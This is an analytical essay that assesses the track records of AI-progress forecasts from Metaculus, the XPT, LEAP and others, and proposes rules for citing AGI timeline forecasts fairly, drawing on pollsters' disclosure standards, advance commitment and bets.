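In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus, with forecast horizons ranging from six months to more than six years. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that 69 of them had resolved clearly by June 2023. Prieto mostly scored the "Metaculus prediction", an aggregate the site calculates by an unpublished method, using its value when each question closed. Writers normally quote the community prediction instead, often years before the event, so a good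 score in Prieto's analysis would not show that the figures they quote are accurate.

Prieto also cites an analysis of 64 resolved AI questions from July 2021. It found weak and inconclusive evidence that Metaculus forecasters had expected AI to progress faster than it did. The Brier scores that Grilo quoted in 2023 are also inconclusive. If scores on single questions typically differ from the average by 0.25, the community prediction's average of 0.254 on thirteen AI questions is uncertain by about 0.07 in either direction.

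The XPT, a 2022 forecasting tournament, included both superforecasters and subject experts, so their forecasts can be compared. The Forecasting Research Institute has scored 38 of its 172 questions. Four of the scored questions were about AI's performance on tests, and the table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
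| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. If the four questions were independent, the results would be about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. But the rapid improvement of language models explains all four results, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. The experts' average probability was 24.6 percent and the superforecasters' was 9.7 percent, which suggests an advantage for the experts of about 2.5 to 1.

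In the XPT, the experts' median date for a system that passes four tests was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. A reader who trusted both groups equally could average the two dates and get 2053. Giving the experts 2.5 times as much weight would bring the date forward to 2050, and ignoring the superforecasters would give 2046. The scores justify a date earlier than 2060, but not one as early as 2030.

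The superforecasters were more accurate than the experts on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, the experts expected $3.50, and it cost $7.50. Perhaps superforecasters expect less change than experts do on most subjects, which makes them more accurate when progress is slow and less accurate when it is fast. Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

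A critic of superforecasters can point out that they gave the Olympiad result a 2.3 percent chance, while an admirer can say that they were as accurate overall as the experts. The Olympiad forecast is more relevant to a claim about AI.

Individual participants' forecasts were no more accurate than assuming no change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. This supports quoting a crowd rather than one of its members, but it doesn't help in choosing between crowds.

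The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom says by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent. If he says so, the experts will have given the actual outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did, but if he doesn't, the superforecasters will have given it only slightly more than the experts, 99 percent against 91.

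### Forecasts for 2025

Epoch AI also analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. The organisers recruited them mainly through X and a newsletter. Half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, so they had much shorter timelines than most experts.

| At the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems | 1.1 | 1.13 |
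| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

These forecasters were good at predicting benchmarks and worse at predicting effects on the world. They underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. They also gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did.

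Epoch AI compared a year's benchmark forecasts from people who expected human-level machines by 2030 with those from people who expected them later. The two groups were about equally accurate, and the slight advantage of the group with longer timelines was not statistically significant. The results therefore give no reason to prefer either group's AGI date, although someone could cite them as proof that people with short timelines understand AI best.

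### What LEAP has shown so far

The Forecasting Research Institute designed LEAP to build up a record of this kind through monthly surveys over three years (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). At its launch the panel had 339 experts (76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists), 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The institute reweights the public's answers to match the American population. Many of the public participants had been especially engaged in earlier research, so they may be more thoughtful than average.

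LEAP panellists give numerical forecasts for events with stated deadlines and explain their reasoning. Not everyone answers every survey. The second included 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public (LEAP, 2025). The Forecasting Research Institute also repeats some questions, which Sarma and colleagues think may help separate real changes of mind from noise and show who updates best. In spring 2026 the institute found that experts and superforecasters expected AI to have more impact than they had expected nine months earlier.

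In the first surveys, experts' forecasts differed little between the four professions. The institute made 408 comparisons between the professions and found significant differences in 7.8 percent of them, when chance alone would produce about 5 percent. Superforecasters' answers differed significantly from experts' in 31 percent of cases, and in those cases superforecasters usually expected less progress.

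LEAP's early results show much the same underestimation as the XPT's. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14 percent of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed.

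The panel also considered the Millennium Prize Problems, some of the hardest open problems in mathematics. In the second survey, the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, a year after the survey, although formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds up, the forecast will have a respectable Brier score of 0.16, even though the panel gave a 40 percent chance that AI wouldn't do this by 2040, more than fourteen years after it did. Someone defending the panel could then quote the 60 percent, while a critic could point to how early the solution came.

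### Todd's comparison

Todd published the broadest comparison of the groups in October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public had most underestimated progress over the previous 18 months, while AI experts had come closer. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He estimated that things they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

Todd included his own forecasts as a LEAP panellist. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel expected. AI reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent in September 2026. Todd had expected 97 percent in 2030. He explains that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the recent acceleration would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the faster and slower trends.

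Todd lists many underestimates. Most panellists expected AI to manage tasks that take a person three hours, with 80 percent reliability, by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue would reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a mathematical problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054. Todd himself had given this a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

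Alexander adds that in the summer of 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5 percent chance of a solution that year. He calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because methods that work on other subjects seem to fail on it, though he notes that some experts see no anomaly. Even if the solution holds up, one surprise proves little, since events given a 5 percent chance should happen one time in twenty. A long series of misses in the same direction is harder to dismiss, although the misses may share a cause, as in the XPT.

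Todd is a party to this debate. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, a view that evidence of rapid progress supports. He also chose which forecasts to discuss. However, he reports his own errors, including several that make him look too cautious, and he points out that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now. The small effect is a reason not to use benchmark scores as a measure of economic change, but it doesn't favour one group of forecasters over another, because Todd and most of the others agreed about it.

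The timing of such a comparison can exaggerate how much forecasters underestimate AI progress. A forecast that puts a milestone too late can be proved wrong on any day before the predicted date, but one that puts it too early can be proved wrong only when that date passes. Suppose 100 milestones each have a 50 percent chance of being reached within ten years, and the same chance of being reached in each year until then if they haven't been already. Forecasters who give each one a 50 percent chance are exactly right. After three years, about 19 milestones will have been reached and none will have missed its deadline, so all the settled cases will look like underestimates.

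This can explain only part of Todd's result. The XPT questions on benchmarks and the survey of forecasts for 2025 had fixed dates, so predicting too much progress counted as an error just as predicting too little did. The XPT participants still expected too little progress on benchmarks, while the survey's short-timeline crowd was roughly right about them.

Todd's verdict on company leaders, even if correct, is only a loose guide to when AGI will arrive. In early 2025 Amodei thought a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" was possible by 2027, about two years away. If the wait were one to three times as long as he suggested, as it was for the six-month predictions, AI of that kind would arrive between 2027 and 2031. Nobody knows whether the same correction applies to a much larger step.

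### Different verdicts on the same people

A reader who wants to show that company leaders exaggerate can cite a very different record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks the "loudest" predictions about AI, had settled five by September 2026 and counted only one as correct, the prediction of a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. Three of the four misses came from company leaders. Elon Musk had said that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei had said that it would soon write 90 percent of code, and Sam Altman had said that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

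Both verdicts can be right. The ledger's managers picked predictions that had been made loudly and marked each as a hit or a miss, so an event that came six months late counted the same as one that never came, whereas Todd asked how late events were. Five predictions are also weak evidence of how often such people are right, since one hit in five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 72 percent.

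*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) shows how much a group's score for its own forecasts can depend on how it averages the results. Lifland and Kokotajlo compared actual progress in 2025 with the pace in their scenario. When they averaged over categories of prediction, AI had moved at 58 to 66 percent of that pace. When they averaged over individual predictions, the mean was 75 percent and the median 84 percent. They based their headline figure of about 65 percent on the lower set and also reported the higher figures, which would have made their forecasts look more accurate. In July 2026 they raised their estimate to about 75 percent after more data came in.

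*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a paper on the dangers of AI, is more one-sided. It says that AI's abilities have "consistently surprised experts for over a decade" and cites cases in which people expected too little. In one, a 2021 contest run by the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt, professional forecasters underestimated AI scores on MATH and MMLU. These cases are real, but the 2021 analysis of Metaculus questions had leaned slightly the other way, and Geoffrey Hinton had wrongly predicted that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete. Both were available in August 2025 and count against "consistently", so the passage meets the test for selective citation.

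The paper also reports that in Steinhardt's contests experts underestimated progress even more than forecasters did. In the XPT, forecasters underestimated it more. Someone can therefore find a contest that supports ranking experts either above or below superforecasters.

### Have the tables turned on AI sceptics?

Sceptics have often dismissed early dates for AGI as speculation and asked for solid evidence. In *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, Schubert (2026) argues that such caution no longer favours late dates. By one estimate, the length of tasks that AI could complete was doubling every three months. AI companies' revenue was also growing so fast that very long timelines would require it to slow dramatically. Schubert thinks the burden of proof is on people who expect such a slowdown.

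Schubert cites evidence against this view. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, economists predicted annual growth of just 3.5 percent by 2050, even if AI outperformed the best humans in research, coding and leadership by 2030. Schubert gives this forecast less weight because the economists may not have grasped how extreme the scenario was. That reason may be too convenient, but Schubert reports the forecast and explains the decision to discount it, so the post does not meet the test for selective citation.

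Schubert's description of one forecast leans towards his own side. The economists expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 61 to 55 percent, which he called a slight drop. The commenter Jacob Peacock pointed out that the share has stayed between 58 and 67 percent since the 1940s, and that even the Covid pandemic lowered it by only about three points.

Yarrow Bouchard replied that the title went far beyond the evidence, arguing that AI companies could earn a lot from narrow products that never lead to AGI, or could be in a bubble. Bouchard also cited critics who reject the research on task length altogether, and called extrapolation without a causal explanation "mysticism". Another commenter answered that other organisations had found similar growth with different tasks, but Bouchard doubted their methods too.

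The XPT results support extrapolation more than Bouchard does, because participants, despite all their explanations, failed to beat a method that just extended the trend. But those questions covered only a few years, and many concerned things that change slowly, so the results don't show that extending a trend would work as well for 2040.

Anthropic's revenue has since provided a small test. In May 2026 a commenter, JoshYou, wrote that it had tripled in one quarter and was approaching $45 billion a year. Tripling every quarter means growing 81-fold in a year. JoshYou expected growth to slow within months, but thought it fairly safe to predict that revenue would still more than double each year after that. By September it was about $65 billion, according to Todd, a pace that would roughly triple it in a year. Growth had quickly slowed from the quarterly tripling, as Bouchard would expect,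 and JoshYou's forecast had held so far.

Ben West, another commenter, gave sceptics credit for mostly changing their minds, or at least for claiming that they had never believed in long timelines. Readers can check that claim only if the sceptic gave a date beforehand. In 2023, titotal predicted no AGI for at least ten years, so AGI before 2033 would prove the prediction wrong. Someone who only called AGI "far off" can later say that this meant fifteen years.

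### Could Yudkowsky claim credit?

The same problem arises for people who expected AGI early. In the spring of 2022, as Metaculus dates for AGI moved earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky mocked the forecasters for updating in "excruciatingly predictable directions" toward conclusions he had reached years before. Jotto compared him to a financial pundit who always warns of a recession and claims credit whenever share prices fall.

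Jotto's post sets four conditions for credit. People must state a forecast in advance, make it clear enough for others to agree on whether it came true, attach a number, and make enough forecasts to rule out luck or cherry-picking. Anyone giving credit should at least require a number and a forecast stated in advance, because otherwise people can adjust what they meant once they know the outcome, and nobody can compare their accuracy with anyone else's.

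Many well-known statements fail this rule, whichever side they favour. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of public statements, includes a remark by Metaculus's co-founder Anthony Aguirre that humanity had "about a year or two left to decide" whether to replace itself with machines. It is hard to imagine an event that would prove this right or wrong. Todd names Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw AI's success in mathematics. But one successful prediction, picked out afterwards, doesn't establish that his next one deserves trust.

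Meeting the rule takes little effort. The AI Futures Project says in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that it found registering its 2025 forecasts in advance useful, and it invites the public to do the same for 2026. Yudkowsky had said he didn't register forecasts because he feared that his stated probabilities would be worse than his intuitions and that dates for AGI would harm people's mental health. Either may be a good reason, but neither entitles him to credit for forecasts he didn't register.

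Yudkowsky's defenders said that he had only claimed that one Metaculus forecast was wrong, and that this didn't require a good record on hundreds of other questions. They also found that in December 2021, when Metaculus's date was about 2052, he had written that his behaviour seemed to reveal a median "well before 2050". Within months, Metaculus's date had moved to 2035.

This earns him a little credit, because he wrote it beforehand and included a year. But 2030 and 2045 both fit "well before 2050", so the forecast is very loose. It was also about AGI, which hasn't arrived. When a crowd forecast moves towards someone's view, that shows only that the crowd changed its opinion, and its earlier forecast may have been closer to the truth.

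Yudkowsky also made the more specific claim that his first remark had implied the Metaculus date would shift again within three years, which it did. A Metaculus user replied that this was too easy to deserve much credit, and put an 80 percent chance on the date moving at least five years earlier at some point in the next three years and an 85 percent chance on it moving at least five years later. Both shifts happened, as the date went from June 2036 in July 2022 to July 2043 that September, and later came back to March 2038.

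A simple model supports the user's point. Suppose the date wanders at random, with no tendency to move earlier or later, and its change over a year has a standard deviation of *s* years. The probability that it will be at least five years earlier at some point in the next three years is

2 × (1 − Φ(5 / (*s*√3))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *s* is ten, this comes to 77 percent, and the probability of a move of the same size in the other direction is also 77 percent. A forecast that the date would move earlier and stay there would have been much more impressive.

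Critics accused Jotto of a double standard for sharing another post, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, in which Ben Garfinkel argued that Yudkowsky had a poor record. Garfinkel also relied on qualitative statements rather than numerical forecasts. Jotto agreed that the post wasn't a forecasting track record, but still thought people could question a pundit nobody can formally score.

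Garfinkel later acknowledged that his post should have explained how he found his examples. While reading old papers and mailing lists about AI risk, he had come to think that Yudkowsky's record was worse than he had realised. Examples gathered this way can show that Yudkowsky made mistakes, but not how often, because Garfinkel did not choose them at random or count the predictions that came true.

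## Proposed rules for citing forecasts fairly

Jotto's conditions for earning credit apply to people who make forecasts. Many people who give a date for AGI are repeating someone else's. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, Sam Clarke (2022) asked them to say whose. They should name the person they trust and explain how they used that person's view, instead of just answering "median 2040". Anyone who asks for a date should also ask how the other person arrived at it.

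Clarke offered three model answers. In the first, the speaker has spent half an hour putting their own numbers into Ajeya Cotra's model and got a median of 2030, but doesn't know the model well enough to say whether they accept all its assumptions. In the second, the speaker adopts Cotra's date because she seems to have thought about the subject most. In the third, the speaker has no independent view and doesn't know whom to defer to.

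Clarke suspected that the dates in circulation came from perhaps ten people, while everyone treated each repetition as a new opinion. That would make people too sure of their dates, and groups who mostly talk to each other would converge for no good reason. A commenter described tracing such a chain in 2018. More than a dozen people had said, on the word of smart people they trusted, that AI would soon reach a certain threshold. When the commenter asked further, the claim turned out to come from Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. They were all repeating his forecast, which proved right about a year later.

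The rule only requires a speaker to add one sentence, but it is hard to follow because people may not know that they are deferring. Another commenter argued that someone who hears "AI is *N* years away" along with technical reasons may think they are judging the reasons when they are actually trusting the speaker. The speaker may also have left out counterarguments. Others pointed out that "deference" can mean adopting an estimate outright or just moving towards it, and Clarke agreed that the word was unclear.

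Clarke's rule addresses circular confirmation but does little about selective citation, because a campaigner can truthfully name Daniel Kokotajlo as their source and still have chosen him for predicting an early date.

### Definitions, scenarios and triggers

Sarma and colleagues at RAND, writing mainly for American officials, advise readers to find out what a forecast is about before comparing it with another. They distinguish three stages: a capable system exists somewhere, people use it widely, and it measurably changes the economy or national security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right. In the United States, productivity across manufacturing rose two to four decades after factories began adopting electricity, though software can spread much faster.

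In exercises that RAND ran in 2024, participants' policy advice varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. Definitions therefore matter in practice, but they take up space. The full criteria for either Metaculus question would fill a paragraph of a newspaper article.

Second, Sarma and colleagues advise using forecasts to build scenarios instead of planning around a single date. They want governments to prepare for early AGI the way defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is. They also want forecasters to say how the odds would change under different policies, because an official can't tell from a 20 percent chance alone whether a particular action would help.

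Using scenarios would make it less important which median somebody quotes, but people could then choose scenarios selectively. A scenario only has to be plausible, serious and neglected, so people on every side can find one that suits them. Sarma and colleagues call a long stagnation in AI plausible but say they do not develop that scenario in detail. Readers may also treat a scenario as a prediction of a date, as some did with *AI 2027*.

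Sarma and colleagues would limit this freedom by having officials decide in advance what would change their minds. One suggested trigger is AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own. Another is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. If either happened, officials would have to revise plans that assume AGI is far away. The second trigger may be hard to check, because AI companies are best placed to measure it and may not want to publish the answer. Both triggers are also reasons to expect AGI sooner. A fair set would include events that should make people expect it later, such as several years without progress on long tasks.

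### Advice for journalists

Neither Metaculus nor the Forecasting Research Institute appears to have published rules for journalists who quote its figures. Metaculus comes closest when it explains that it invites essays about its forecasts because a number alone may not give people enough information to act on. Its question pages show the 25th and 75th percentiles beside the median, so a writer can quote the range too. For some public figures, Metaculus also lists predictions, with their sources and dates, next to related community forecasts. Readers can use these pages to compare an executive's predicted date with the crowd's, provided both concern the same event.

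Writers can also embed an interactive Metaculus forecast in a website or blog, as *Now You Can Share & Embed All Question Types* (christian, 2023) explains. The chart may update after the text is written, so the writer still has to state when they read any figure they quote. For example, an article from January 2026 that discussed a median of 2033 could now appear beside a chart showing 2030.

Reporters can find more advice about prediction markets, most of it written with elections in mind. In *Prediction Markets, News Reporting and Ethical Stakes*, Vincent, who directs journalism ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, warns them not to present odds as if they were polls, since one rich trader can move the price of a contract that few others trade. He cites a study of 1.72 million accounts in which 3 percent of traders were mostly responsible for finding the right price. He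 also thinks audiences have a right to know about deals such as Kalshi's partnerships with CNN and CNBC, whose financial terms are unclear.

A reporter who followed this advice in a story about the "best AI model" would say how much money had been traded and which leaderboard settles the contract. That takes a sentence or two, and it would have prevented the confusion over Google's odds in October 2026.

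Even a well-explained probability can mislead. In *A Bet Is Not a Poll* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2026), the editor Nathaniel Rakich says that people see a 70 percent chance and round it up to 100. Readers may do something similar when they take a median of 2030 to mean that AGI will arrive in 2030, although the crowd thinks a later date is just as likely. G. Elliott Morris, who used to run the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, says in the same article that nobody has to report betting odds at all. If journalists applied that to every crowd forecast about AI, their readers would mostly hear dates from executives and campaigners, with no crowd forecast to compare them with.

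### What pollsters disclose

Opinion pollsters have dealt with selective and careless quotation for much longer than crowd forecasters have. In *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026), their professional body in the United States, the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), lists twelve items that researchers should publish with any result. Several of these would suit a date forecast on Metaculus and would have helped in cases from the AI debate.

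| What pollsters disclose | Equivalent for a Metaculus date | Where it would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Exact wording of the question | The tests a system has to pass | The climate report's "all relevant tasks" |
| Who took part and how they came to | Volunteers who chose the question | The article that listed Metaculus among expert predictions |
| Dates of data collection | The day the writer read the forecast | 80,000 Hours' outdated chart caption |
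| Precision of the result | The 25th and 75th percentiles | Leong's title, which gave only medians |
| Who conducted and paid for the research | Who runs the site and who funds it | The "independent" European assessment that RAND also published |
| Any use of AI | Whether the figure includes bots | No known case |

The percentiles show how uncertain the forecasters are. They are not a margin of error, which shows how far a random sample may differ from the whole population. Metaculus has no random sample, and for surveys of volunteers AAPOR wants researchers either to explain the model behind any claim of precision or to state that they make no such claim.

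The last row may soon matter more, since AI systems now make competitive forecasts. AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) tells researchers to identify any AI-generated answers and not to use words such as "poll" for AI-generated data. A similar rule would stop writers from presenting the output of several chatbots as the opinion of a crowd.

Two other duties in the code come closer to a rule on citation. Researchers who cite other people's work have to describe it accurately, including how comparable it is. They also have to correct factual distortions of their own data, even when a partner or client is responsible, in a forum as similar as possible to the original. If Metaculus had accepted the second duty, its staff would have had to ask for a correction to the climate report. Correcting every such distortion could take a lot of time, because the AGI question is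 one of the site's most cited. AAPOR adds that a difference of interpretation is not necessarily a distortion, so the staff would often have to judge which they were dealing with.

Disclosure also has limits. AAPOR (2024) calls transparency the best single sign that an organisation is trying to do good research, but an organisation can try and still do poor research. Through its *Transparency Initiative*, AAPOR recognises organisations that publish their methods, but it does not judge the quality of those methods. The code also binds only researchers, not the people who quote them. A campaigner could complete every row of the table for a forecast with an early date without mentioning that a forecast with a later date exists.

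### How the LEAP report came to be corrected

The Forecasting Research Institute's correction of its first LEAP report shows how disclosure can help. In November 2025 the institute presented a predicted vote share of 23 percent as the chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. In that scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and independently develops new cures for cancer. Experts also appeared to give "slow" progress a 28 percent chance.

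Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, began with a different complaint, that the "slow" scenario already included AI that could do about half of all freelance software jobs lasting eight hours, so panellists who expected little progress had no suitable option. On 14 November Bouchard added the report's exact question (p. 104), which concerned the scenario "best matching" AI progress in 2030.

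One of the report's authors replied that the institute should have included the words "best matching" and promised to add them, but defended calling the results probabilities. Asking experts to predict the panel's verdict gives the institute something it can score in 2030, which lets it reward accuracy.

On 20 November Bouchard added the objection that a predicted share isn't a probability. The size of the resulting error depends on how far an expert trusts the panel. Let *q* be the expert's probability that progress will really be rapid, *a* the share of panellists who would choose "rapid" in that case, and *b* the share who would choose it otherwise. The average share the expert should expect is

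*s* = *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*.

An expert who puts *a* at 90 percent and *b* at 20 percent would answer 23 percent while giving rapid progress only a 4 percent chance. With *a* at 70 percent and *b* at 5 percent, the same answer would imply a 28 percent chance. Without knowing *a* and *b*, readers can't work out the expert's probability of rapid progress from the answer.

The forum user titotal agreed with Bouchard and raised the matter with the institute. By 2 December the institute had changed both the report and its forum announcement to say that the average expert thinks 23 percent of panellists will choose the rapid scenario.

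The correction was possible because the institute had printed the full question, so Bouchard only had to compare page 104 with the summary. It also helped that the authors answered critics in public and were willing to change their text, and that the dispute was about the question's wording, which everyone could check. By contrast, ARK Invest's footnote doesn't explain how the company arrived at a wait of 80 years, so outsiders who doubt the figure can't correct it.

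Even so, the corrections didn't fix everything. At least one panellist said he had misread the question in the same way, and rewording the report can't show how many others did. After the institute corrected its announcement, an automatically generated summary below it still gave the 23 percent as a chance of rapid progress. Bouchard's first complaint was also unresolved. The report's author replied that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened, which suggests that no baseline would have satisfied everyone.

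### Committing in advance

A writer could go further and announce which source they will follow before knowing what it will show. No author seems to have proposed this for AGI dates, but RAND's triggers use the same idea. If a campaign group and a sceptical newsletter had both promised at the start of 2025 to report the median on the strong Metaculus question every six months, both would have had to tell their readers about the delay in 2025 and the reversal in 2026.

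Such a promise stops people from switching sources when the forecasts no longer support their argument, but not from choosing a source that has always favored their view, since everybody already knows that Metaculus gives earlier dates than superforecasters do. A source can also go out of date, as the 2023 researcher survey has, or come to depend on something irrelevant, as the weak question may have. Writers therefore need a way to change sources. They could announce the change, give the reason and quote both sources for the next year.

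Another possible rule is to quote the figure least helpful to one's own case. If the argument still holds with that figure, readers needn't worry about how the writer chose the others. PauseAI's argument from precaution would still hold with LEAP's date of 2050, and a sceptic could quote Metaculus's date of 2030 and explain why four short tests are not enough. The rule would also help with what a commenter on Clarke's post called "anti-deference". People in a community that worries about AI may dismiss critics such as the psychologist Gary Marcus just because they contradict the community.

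Taken literally, though, the rule only swaps the extremes. With eight sources, the campaigner would quote the latest date and the sceptic the earliest, and they would still be about 14 years apart. The least helpful figure may also be the least reliable, such as one from an old survey or a market with three traders. A better version would have writers quote their preferred figure next to the least helpful recent one with a similar definition. Someone would still have to decide which definitions are similar, and two figures don't show where most of the others lie.

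#### Why a refused bet proves little

The sceptical forum post from January 2025 offered a $10,000 bet against superintelligence by the end of 2028 as a test of people's sincerity. Its author planned to donate any winnings to animal welfare, and also wrote to prominent people who worry about AI, but found no taker.

A bet makes a vague belief precise and gives both sides a reason to be honest. But people may refuse one for reasons other than insincerity or the fear of being unable to collect after a disaster. A person may expect AGI by 2030 but not superintelligence by 2028. The Metaculus question also measured the time from weak AGI to superintelligence, so a dispute over weak AGI could leave the question of superintelligence unsettled. A donor may also have a better use for $10,000 than a bet with a stranger.

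Suppose 95 percent of people who sincerely believe in early dates would refuse such a bet, as would 99 percent of people who don't. Someone who put the chance that a person was sincere at 50 percent should lower it to 49 percent after a refusal and raise it to 83 percent after an acceptance. These percentages are only an illustration, but when almost everyone refuses, we learn much more from an acceptance than from a refusal.

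Better terms can remove one of the excuses. A commenter suggested that the sceptic pay first. The believer keeps the money if superintelligence arrives by the deadline, and otherwise returns it with an extra fraction *x* on top. Ignoring interest, the believer comes out ahead on average if they give superintelligence a probability above

*x* / (1 + *x*).

At *x* = 1 the threshold is 50 percent, and at *x* = 0.5 it is 33 percent. The believer no longer has to collect after a catastrophe, but the sceptic has to trust the believer to repay years later. The post's author reported making a similar bet.

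Requiring people who cite forecasts to bet would still be a poor general rule. It favours those who can afford to lose, and some people aren't allowed to take part. ProPublica, for example, bars its journalists from betting on news events in prediction markets. Vincent describes one danger of mixing betting with reporting. In March 2026, a reporter received death threats over his description of a missile's impact after people had wagered more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel on a certain day. If large sums depended on whether a system counted as AGI, the people who had to decide might face similar pressure.

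### A one-line claim, rewritten

Most of these rules can fit into ordinary prose. A typical claim might read:

> Forecasters expect AGI in 2030.

A fairer version would be:

> In mid-2026, volunteer forecasters on Metaculus gave a median date of November 2030 for a single AI system that can pass a long Turing test, answer exam questions, solve programming problems and assemble a model car. The middle half of their forecast ran from March 2028 to October 2036. That spring, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel expected AI to outperform top professionals at nearly all desk work by 2050, assuming it does so this century.

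The rewrite names the question's tests, the group, the time of reading and the range, and its second sentence gives a later date with its own definition and condition. It leaves out the headcount of 1,900 because far fewer people determine the current median. Metaculus's median had moved to April 2030 by late 2026, but the rewrite keeps the earlier median because the range comes from that reading, and combining the new median with the old range would describe a forecast that nobody made. A writer with the question page open could take all three dates from it and give the exact day of the reading.

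The new version is more than ten times as long as the old one, which is too long for a headline. A headline writer could use "Metaculus crowd expects AI to pass four tests by 2030" and put the rest in the article. A sceptic planning to write "Experts expect AGI in 2050" could use the same two sentences in the opposite order.
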